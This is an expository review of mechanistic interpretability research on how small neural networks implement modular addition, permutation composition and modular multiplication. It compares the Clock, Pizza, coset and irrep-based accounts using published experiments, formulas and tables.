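Trained networks use many more than the four absolute values this recipe needs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how the neurons work together. Each neuron responds to midpoints in the direction of some angle φ and raises the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. When these directions are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral proportional to cos ω(a + b − c). In their main network, the sum was within 3–5% of the integral at each of the four key frequencies.

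The method works poorly for pairs that lie almost opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues uses the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. At frequency 3, two numbers that differ by 10 are almost exactly half a turn apart, so their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. At frequency 17, the midpoint of the same pair is 0.93 from the centre, so the second circle still gives a clear answer.

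Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only chosen circles in the embedding. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of all questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on *a* − *b*.

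### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. One measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. If a network uses only their average, changing either one has the same effect, and the measure is 1. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33. The first score is weak evidence about what the network learned in training, since constant attention more or less forces this symmetry.

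Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low when the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues use gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock and treat distance irrelevance as decisive for identifying Pizza.

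Comparing each formula with the logits distinguishes the two algorithms less reliably. After isolating single circles in the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%. But the Clock formula would explain 81% even in an ideal Pizza network. The Pizza formula's extra factor, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, averages 2/π over all pairs, and its square averages 1/2, so the Clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π² ≈ 0.81 of the variance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) got the same figure from artificial logits, both when they compared the Clock formula with Pizza logits and when they compared the Pizza formula with Clock logits. They concluded that explained variance alone cannot separate the two algorithms.

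It can even point to the wrong one. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a constant-attention network and found that Clock explained 98% of the variance and Pizza only 86%. They traced this to a second, weaker wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. Writing the Pizza factor as a sum of waves shows why this matters:

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos ω(a − b) − smaller terms.

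The constant term, 2/π, gives Clock logits. The next term, multiplied by cos ω(a + b − c), equals a multiple of cos ω(2a − c) + cos ω(2b − c), which wrongly favours the answers 2*a* and 2*b*. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports spurious peaks at these two answers, even in an idealised network that uses every frequency. The double-frequency waves that Yip and colleagues found contribute the same term with a minus sign. If the waves cancelled this term completely, the Clock formula would explain 99% of the variance in what remained, close to the measured 98%. So a network can average its inputs and still produce Clock-like logits.

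### Changing the attention

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying its attention rate, which blends constant attention weights (rate 0) with ordinary attention (rate 1). At a width of 128, networks with low rates mostly learned Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned Clock, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at higher rates. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, because each attention weight remains a single number.

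Networks with full attention can still learn the Pizza algorithm. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained one of width 1,024 that scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance and 0.995 on gradient symmetricity, which makes it a Pizza network by both measures. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a Clock network and then fade.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings passed a strict test for circularity. Among the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer passed, but only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

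### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, proposes that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders modulo those factors identify it. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Modulo 91, the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 form one coset (3, 10, 17 and so on), and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 form another (10, 23, 36 and so on). The only number in both cosets is 10.

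A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. A wave of frequency 17 modulo 59 has nearly the same value at 0, 7 and 14, because each step of 7 advances it by 17 × 7 = 119 fifty-ninths of a turn, which is two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn. A run of numbers in steps of 7 is therefore an approximate coset for this wave, and a ReLU neuron tuned to the wave is active only on such runs. Neurons tuned to other frequencies have other step sizes, and the right answer is where their runs overlap.

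The idea came from a failed prediction by McCracken and colleagues, who expected networks with composite moduli to use exact cosets. The networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not divide it. Neurons with either kind of frequency looked alike, so the team widened the definition of a coset to cover both.

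The theory also says how many frequencies a network needs. For *m* frequencies chosen at random, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for modulus 59 and eight for modulus 10,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the network had constant attention, ordinary attention or none. Networks without attention also used only a handful of frequencies, as long as they had a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer.

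The logarithmic growth is good evidence that the networks share something, but it concerns how many waves a network needs to separate the answers and reveals little about how the network produces them. The claim that neurons activate on approximate cosets is weaker evidence, because it largely restates that each neuron uses a single frequency. Any wave is positive on a run of neighbours around its circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that every sinusoidal function fits their definition. They also compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and allow that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the same features very differently.

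### The shape of the hidden layer's input

Two later papers by an overlapping team make a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, conclude that Clock and Pizza are not distinct, because both architectures have the same kind of neuron in the first hidden layer. Before the ReLU, its input is close to

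cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ),

a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no product. Products appear later, in deeper layers and in the logits.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, turn this into a geometric test. They take all the neurons with one frequency and examine the shape their inputs form over all pairs (*a*, *b*). If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock account, the points would lie on a circle, with one point for each sum. If the neurons follow the formula above with φ = ψ, two coordinates describe each point. These coordinates give the midpoints of the Pizza algorithm, which fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the points need four coordinates and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for *a* and one for *b*.

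In this test, a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues both produced discs. In both networks, the neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were close, a dependence on *a* − *b* that was supposed to distinguish Pizza networks from Clock networks. A network without attention that received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added produced a torus.

The pattern held in a larger sample. Across 703 trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which input pair activated each neuron most, then compared the distributions of these pairs between designs. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.02–0.03, while the side-by-side networks differed from both by 0.17–0.21. In a separate set with 100 random seeds for each design, they distinguished discs from circles by counting holes, since a disc has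 none and a circle has one. The first layer mostly gave discs for both kinds of attention, and the logits tended towards circles.

Distance irrelevance is also harder to interpret for side-by-side networks, which score high on it although they have no attention to multiply with. Sager and colleagues trained side-by-side networks with many different learning rules, and all scored at least 0.97. They rightly take this as good evidence against Pizza, but it does not show that the networks multiply in the way the Clock account describes.

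### Mechanism or level of description?

This dispute is mostly about the level of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all their networks as computing one map, from a torus with an angle for each input to a circle with an angle for the sum. That map is modular addition itself, so any correct network with circular embeddings and outputs computes it. They also say that different architectures split the map into different intermediate steps, which are what Zhong and colleagues meant by different algorithms.

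The one real disagreement about mechanism is whether attention multiplies the inputs before the hidden layer does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice. The discs support this for the networks they examined, but the claim is too broad, because Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that multiply waves in *a* and *b*. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report some neurons with an added product-like term, only in networks with ordinary attention, and describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. Networks with the two kinds of attention overlap but are not the same. On a measure comparing their gradient symmetricity, they differed by 0.02–0.03 for the neurons' preferred inputs and by 0.78 for all possible inputs.

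Finding the Fourier basis reduces the problem to how the network combines two points on a circle to produce a third. It does not show whether the network multiplies their coordinates, averages them or does some of each, because the frequencies in the weights look the same whether it multiplies or averages. The evidence that separated these possibilities came from how the logits depend on *a* − *b*, how they respond to changes in each embedding, and what the hidden layer receives.

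## Composing permutations: a predicted basis and three accounts of the circuit

In modular addition, analysts found the waves in the weights before working out the reasons for them. Chughtai and colleagues instead started from representation theory, wrote down an algorithm that composes the elements of any finite group, and then looked for it in networks trained to compose permutations. According to their acknowledgements, the project began with a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the connection between representation theory and the permutations of five objects. Marks contributed the core idea of the algorithm, and Nanda developed the complete version.

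The prediction generalised what Nanda and colleagues had already found for modular addition. Addition is commutative, and rotations of a plane are enough to describe it, but permutations need larger matrices. The earlier result did not guarantee that a network would learn those matrices.

### An algorithm for any finite group

Choose an irrep ρ, and write *ab* for the permutation that comes from doing *b* first and then *a*. The algorithm has three steps:

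1. Turn the inputs *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is the character of ρ at abc⁻¹.

For the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the algorithm works if the character is largest at the identity. In a group of 120 elements, the 120th power of any element *g* is the identity. The 120th power of ρ(g) is therefore the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a complex number whose 120th power is 1. Such numbers lie on the unit circle, so their real parts are at most 1. The character is the trace of ρ(g), which is the sum of its *d* eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed *d*. It equals *d* only if every eigenvalue is 1, in which case ρ(g) is the identity matrix. If the irrep is faithful, meaning that it gives every element a different matrix, only the right answer gets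 the top score.

Only the second step multiplies one input by the other, because the output weights can store the fixed matrices ρ(c⁻¹). For addition modulo *p*, the score is 2 cos ω(a + b − c), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

The 120 permutations of five objects have seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the four-dimensional ones, the standard irrep, comes from the 5×5 matrices that reorder a vector's coordinates, after removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which they all leave unchanged. Its character is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. With this irrep, the score of *c* is therefore the number of objects that *c* and *ab* send to the same place, minus 1.

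| How *c* differs from *ab* | Number of answers | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| a cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| a cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The sign irrep cannot solve the task alone, but it helps the standard irrep. The standard irrep's highest-scoring wrong answers are one swap away from the correct answer, and the sign irrep lowers their scores.

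### Looking for the algorithm in a trained network

The main network in the study looks up one vector for *a* and another for *b*, combines them in a layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and computes 120 logits from the neurons' outputs. It has no attention. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs.

If the network uses the algorithm, its logits should be a weighted sum of characters, and an analyst can check this without examining the network's internals. The logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character and zero with the others. Because characters of different irreps are orthogonal, the squares of these correlations can be added, which shows that the two characters together explained 84.8% of the variance. Keeping only these two directions in the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

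The same two irreps dominated the weights. Of the 120 independent functions on the group, 17 accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance in the embeddings and 94% in the output weights. One of these functions came from the sign irrep and 16 from the standard irrep. In random weights, the 17 would account for about 14% of the variance. Of the neurons, 119 belonged to the standard irrep and seven to the sign irrep, while the other two were never active.

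The ablation results were consistent with this. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that depends on the standard matrix of *ab* raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (4.79). Removing the corresponding part for the sign irrep raised it only to 0.0009.

The evidence for the second step, the multiplication, was thinner. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read the multiplication directly from the neurons. If *s* and *t* are each 1 or −1, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, and four ReLUs can compute the left side. For the standard irrep, they projected the neurons' activity onto combinations of the entries of ρ(ab), then recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly. The projection guaranteed a close match as long as all 16 entries were present. The match therefore shows that the output layer can read the product's matrix from the neurons,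 but not how the neurons computed it. They wrote only that they expected larger matrices to work much like the sign.

They then repeated the analysis on seven groups: two cyclic groups, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. For each group they trained four networks with attention and four without. In every case, the key irreps accounted for an average of at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights.

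The logits fitted less well. The characters of the key irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits in the best of the four attention-free networks for five objects, and 39%, 59% and 60% in the other three. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs, which can only approximate a matrix product and leave other terms behind.

### A failed prediction about dimension

Chughtai and colleagues also tried to predict which irreps a network would learn. They assumed that networks tend to learn simple irreps and that irreps of smaller dimension are simpler. Because the smallest faithful irreps have dimension 4, they expected networks to learn none larger than that. They also expected it to be arbitrary whether a network learned the standard irrep or the sign-standard irrep, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign.

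Neither expectation held in the 50 networks trained on five objects. Five-dimensional irreps were common, and the standard irrep appeared much more often than its twin, although the twin gives better performance for the same total weight. Dimension had some effect, since the one-dimensional sign irrep was consistently learned first and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. But it could not explain why the standard irrep was more common than its twin, which has the same dimension.

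### Neurons that sort permutations

Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture, training 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They also began with the group Fourier transform and noticed the concentration on a few irreps. Their interpretation changed when they looked at the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. Each input is the sum of a contribution from *a* and one from *b*, and each contribution took only a few values and was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They searched all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects for the best match. For the vast majority of neurons, the variance within the cosets was less than a millionth of the total.

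One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. It tests whether *ab* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. That happens exactly when *b* moves this object to some place *n* and *a* then moves whatever is in place *n* to place 1. Let *m* be the place whose contents *a* moves to place 1. The neuron assigns one number to *m* and another to *n*, and adds them:

| | *n* = 1 (−4) | *n* = 2 (−2) | *n* = 3 (0) | *n* = 4 (2) | *n* = 5 (4) |
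|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***m* = 1** (4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| ***m* = 2** (2) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| ***m* = 3** (0) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ***m* = 4** (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| ***m* = 5** (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The 24 permutations *a* with the same *m* form a coset of the subgroup that fixes place 1. The 24 permutations *b* with the same *n* form a coset of the subgroup that fixes place 5.

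The sum is zero only on the diagonal, where *m* = *n* and the product moves the object from place 5 to place 1. The ReLU also sets negative sums to zero, so the neuron can be inactive whether or not the product makes this move, but it is active only when the product doesn't. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active where the first neuron's sum is negative. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of all answers that make the move. With similar neurons for all 25 combinations of a starting place and a destination, only the right answer avoids every penalty, so the network can find it without multiplying two matrices.

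Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained networks. If the neurons depend on two numbers cancelling, reversing the sign of one contribution should ruin the answers, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because one neuron can then compute what would otherwise take two. The results matched these predictions, as the middle column of this table shows.

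| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| swap the embeddings of *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the sign of *a*'s contribution | 0% | 0% |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| add noise with mean 1 to the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.8% |
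| add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The right-hand column comes from *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks have no useful cosets to sort numbers into. Yet each change moved performance in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't gives little reason to prefer it to other accounts.

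### Why cosets also look like irreps

Stander and colleagues also explained why a network that sorts permutations into cosets would show the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had found. If a function is 1 on a subgroup *H* and 0 elsewhere, its Fourier coefficient at an irrep ρ is the sum of the matrices ρ(h) over all *h* in *H*. This sum is zero unless some nonzero vector is left unchanged by every ρ(h). Moving from *H* to one of its cosets only multiplies the coefficient by another matrix, so a zero coefficient stays zero. For the subgroup that keeps one place fixed, only the trivial and standard irreps have such vectors. In the example, the five values of each contribution to the neuron average to zero, so the trivial component is zero and the contribution lies entirely in the standard irrep.

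The logits have a similar explanation. Each coset here consists of the permutations that send a given place *i* to a given place *j*, so the number of cosets that *c* shares with *ab* is the number of places where they agree. This number equals the standard character plus 1. A network could produce it by counting agreements, without any matrices.

The correspondence is less neat for most other subgroups, whose cosets involve several irreps. For example, the ten symmetries of a pentagon form a subgroup whose cosets draw mainly, and equally, on the two five-dimensional irreps. Yet neurons that sorted by these cosets used only one of the two, and which one varied between runs. Stander and colleagues said they could not explain why neurons always settle on a single irrep. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved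 that this happens in networks with squared activations. Conversely, the matrix-multiplication account does not explain why a neuron would be constant on cosets.

### Vectors that an irrep shuffles

Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both patterns. For three objects, the matrices of the two-dimensional irrep move the corners of a triangle onto one another. For five objects, the matrices of the standard irrep also move five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, w₁ to w₅, onto one another. The matrix of a permutation that moves place 2 to place 4 takes w₂ to w₄. They extracted such sets of vectors from trained weights, and found the corners of a tetrahedron in networks trained on permutations of four objects and the corners of an icosahedron in networks trained on the even permutations of five.

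Each neuron in their circuit has two of these vectors, wᵢ and wⱼ, and a third vector *u* that all the neurons share. It computes

ReLU(wᵢ · ρ(a)u − u · ρ(b)wⱼ),

and its weight to the answer *c* is −wᵢ · ρ(c)wⱼ, up to scale. The matrices only rotate and reflect, so wᵢ · ρ(a)u equals u · ρ(a⁻¹)wᵢ. Since each matrix only shuffles the five vectors, ρ(a⁻¹)wᵢ is some wₘ and ρ(b)wⱼ is some wₙ. The input to the ReLU is then u · wₘ − u · wₙ, the difference between two of only five numbers. If these numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and *i* = 1 and *j* = 5, this is the neuron in the example from Stander and colleagues.

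A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs (*i*, *j*). Writing v(m) for u · wₘ, the outputs of these neurons add up to

score(c) = constant − Σⱼ ReLU(v(a⁻¹c(j)) − v(b(j))).

For each object, the formula compares the place where *b* put it, b(j), with the place where *b* would have to put it for *c* to be right. The right answer gets no penalty because the two places match for every object. If the answer is wrong, they differ for some objects. The differences add up to zero, because both lists contain the same five numbers in different orders. So if the numbers are all distinct, at least one difference is positive and the wrong answer loses points.

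Stander and colleagues found that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, which they described as a very strange property. The formula also explains this drop. Since the differences add up to zero, the positive ones make up exactly half of the total absolute difference. The absolute value therefore doubles every lead, which would turn a loss of about 10⁻⁶ into one of about 10⁻¹² or less.

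The second finding is that characters fit the logits poorly. The standard character gives the same score to every answer that is off by one swap. In this circuit, the penalty depends on which places are swapped. With the five values above, it is 2 for places 1 and 2, but 8 for places 1 and 5. Across all 120 answers, the standard character explains only 53% of the variance in the circuit's scores. The low figures in some of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained may therefore be due less to imprecise multiplication than to a circuit that did not compute characters exactly.

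Wu and colleagues also proved that a function on the group has the form they describe if and only if it lies in a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. The earlier teams had each identified one of these two conditions on a single embedding function. Neither had described how the neurons work together, with a shared vector *u*, every pair present and all pairs weighted equally.

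### Twenty-five neurons or a hundred

The circuit may also explain why networks tend to learn the standard irrep rather than the sign-standard irrep, which has the same dimension. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors in a set that the irrep permutes. For the standard irrep, the smallest such set has five vectors. The sign-standard irrep also reverses each vector when the permutation is odd, so its set must include the five opposite vectors too, and its circuit needs four times as many neurons.

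| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| first five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues point out that this order matches how often the irreps appeared in the 50 networks. The match is most convincing at the two ends of the table. The standard irrep was the most common of the five, and the six-dimensional irrep, whose complete circuit would need about three times as many neurons as the network had, never appeared. The middle of the table is weaker evidence, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the other three irreps as about equally common. Some networks must also have incomplete circuits. One of the four attention-free networks for five objects used the standard irrep, its twin and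 a five-dimensional irrep, but complete circuits for all three would need at least 161 neurons, and the network had only 128.

This explanation came after the result it explains, but it does suggest a new prediction, that networks with more neurons should use the sign-standard irrep more often. The transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on five objects had 512 neurons, and two of the four used it in place of the standard irrep. This fits the prediction, but four networks are too few to be conclusive, and the transformers also differed from the other networks in having attention.

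### Proving accuracy from an explanation

The interventions had failed to distinguish between the accounts, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which had applied it to small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The premise is that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. An explanation is better when the proved accuracy is closer to the real accuracy and the proof takes less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

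The proof begins by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. A program then calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others in the idealised network, and the most that the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also get the question right. The share of questions that pass this test is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful. For Wu and colleagues' circuit, the program only has to calculate the lead for one question, because the idealised network's scores depend only on how an answer differs from the right one.

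They trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Checking all 14,400 questions took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The proofs from their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave a mean bound of 50.4%. Proofs from the coset account gave 0% for every network. (The 0.75 seconds do not include the time needed to find each network's vectors, a fragile step that Wu and colleagues ran several times, keeping the best result.)

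The mean was 50.4% because the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 55 of them fitted their description, with a mean bound of 91.7%. In the other 45, either the vector *u* varied from neuron to neuron or some of the pairs were missing. Networks with a varying *u* also had higher losses and larger weights, so they may have got stuck in a worse solution. How the 45 networks reach the right answer remains unexplained. The description also failed for 48% of networks trained on four objects and for 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

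The 0% for the coset account shows that the account is too incomplete to guarantee any accuracy. A proof has to allow for the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something open, and the coset account does not specify which values a neuron assigns to its cosets or how large the output weights are. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. The account's observation about individual neurons still held in every network they examined. They did not attempt a proof from the matrix-multiplication account, which does not specify how the ReLUs multiply and so does not show how to build an idealised network.

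### Evidence for the basis and evidence for the algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues' prediction about the basis has held up. It could easily have failed, since weights with no special relation to the group would have spread over all seven irreps instead of concentrating in a few. Stander and colleagues found the same concentration, though they rejected the proposed algorithm, and Wu and colleagues found it in all the networks they examined. Stander and colleagues relied on the basis for the first half of their investigation. Wu and colleagues found their circuit by writing each neuron's weights in terms of matrix entries and then asking which combinations of entries appeared in the neurons' weights.

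It was a mistake to treat this success as support for the whole algorithm. The low rank of the embeddings, the grouping of the neurons and the ablations all concern which subspaces the network uses. A network that sorts permutations into cosets uses the same subspaces, so it would have passed the same tests. The correlation with characters doesn't distinguish the algorithms either, since counting agreements also produces it. The algorithms differ in how the neurons combine *a* and *b*, and Chughtai and colleagues had worked out this mechanism only for the sign irrep. This is the one irrep that cannot distinguish the algorithms, because multiplying two signs is the same operation as sorting permutations into even and odd.

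A plot in their appendix hints at the alternative, showing the embeddings clustering into cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They were unsure whether the clusters meant anything, because the subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method is partly random. Their algorithm did not require cosets, and they did not pursue them.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) separates what representation theory proves about these networks from what researchers have observed. The theory proves that the algorithm gives the right answer. Researchers found empirically that trained networks compute products with a subset of the irreps, and they still learn which irreps a particular network will use only after training it.

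## Modular multiplication: structure that the wrong Fourier basis hides

Chughtai and colleagues could predict the basis of their permutation networks because they knew which group the task belonged to. The input symbols alone don't reveal the group. The numbers 1 to 112 appear in both addition and multiplication modulo 113, but the two operations form different groups, so theory gives them different bases. If an analyst applies the sines and cosines of addition to a network that multiplies, every frequency appears at about the same strength, even when the network uses only a few waves from the multiplication basis.

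### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Multiplication modulo a prime *p* is not a group on all *p* numbers, because 0 has no inverse. The other *p* − 1 numbers do form a group, with 1 as the identity. At least one of them is a generator, a number whose powers run through the whole group. Modulo 7, 3 is a generator:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

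The sixth power is 1 again, so the exponents repeat every 6. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power of 3 is 5, which is the right answer because 2 × 6 = 12 = 7 + 5.

Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers in a different order. For any prime *p*, the multiplicative basis consists of the cosines and sines of 2πk·log(a)/(p − 1), while the additive basis consists of waves in *a* itself. To use the multiplicative basis, an analyst sorts the symbols by logarithm and applies the ordinary Fourier transform. There are 48 possible generators modulo 113, and they all give the same basis with the frequencies numbered differently.

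With one-hot inputs, multiplication modulo 113 (without 0) is the same task for a network as addition modulo 112, so networks should learn the same methods for both. If an analyst shuffled the order of an addition network's inputs before applying the Fourier transform, its spectrum would be just as confusing as a multiplication network's.

### Why one wave turns into every frequency

The simplest multiplicative wave modulo 7 is 1 at numbers with an even logarithm and −1 at those with an odd one. Its values alternate between 1 and −1 when the numbers are ordered by logarithm, but in the usual order from 1 to 6 they are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1. If we set the wave to 0 at 0, all its additive cosine coefficients are zero, and its sine coefficients at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are √7, √7 and −√7, where √7 is about 2.65.

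This happens for every prime. Let χ(a) = e^(2πik·log(a)/(p−1)) for some frequency *k* other than 0, and let χ(0) = 0. This function is a multiplicative character, which means that χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). Its additive coefficient at frequency *m* is

χ̂(m) = Σₐ χ(a) e^(−2πima/p),

which number theorists call a Gauss sum. If *m* is not 0, substitute b = ma. As *a* runs through the nonzero numbers, so does *b*, and χ(a) = χ(b)/χ(m). The sum becomes

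χ̂(m) = χ̂(1)/χ(m).

Since χ(m) has length 1, the coefficient has the same size at every nonzero frequency. It is zero at frequency 0 because the values of χ sum to zero. The Fourier transform multiplies the total squared size of a function by *p*, so here the total grows from p − 1 to p(p − 1), split equally among the p − 1 nonzero frequencies. Each of these coefficients therefore has size √p, or about 10.6 when *p* is 113.

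A real-valued network stores cosines and sines instead of complex numbers. The additive spectrum of either wave alone can be uneven, but at each nonzero frequency the squared magnitudes of the pair's Fourier coefficients add up to *p*. If the network stores both waves equally strongly along perpendicular directions, its additive spectrum is flat. Adding more key frequencies along other directions raises the spectrum but keeps it flat. A network with four clean multiplicative waves can therefore appear to use all 56 additive frequencies.

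The additive spectrum retains one trace of the structure. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, so χ(−1) is 1 when *k* is even and −1 when *k* is odd. Waves with even *k* have the same value at *a* and −*a*, so they consist only of additive cosines, while waves with odd *k* consist only of sines. A network with mostly even key frequencies should therefore have stronger cosines than sines, but it needs at least one odd frequency to distinguish *a* from −*a*.

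### The reports of a dense spectrum

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that make a small network add modulo *p*. The same network can also learn to multiply modulo *p*, but the paper gives no formula for those weights.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97 and examined them in the additive basis. They reported that multiplication "employs all the frequencies equally with cosine bias", both in the embedding and in the matrix from the neurons to the logits. They also measured the share of cosines and sines that were more than half as strong as the strongest cosine or sine, respectively. During grokking, this share fell in networks trained on addition but stayed at 100% in those trained on multiplication.

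An idealised set of multiplicative waves would produce the same result. Some of the cosine bias could come from key frequencies that are even, and more could come from the symbol 0, which these networks also had to handle, because a spike at 0 contains every additive cosine at equal strength and no sines. Furuta and colleagues also trained networks on ab + a + b, which equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and so is multiplication with every symbol shifted by one. The spectrum was again dense but now included sines, as expected, because shifting a cosine mixes in a sine.

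Furuta and colleagues wrote that multiplication requires components at all frequencies. This is too strong, because only a description in the additive basis requires them. But they did not conclude that multiplication networks lack a simple algorithm, and they stated that they did not try to describe the learned method in closed form.

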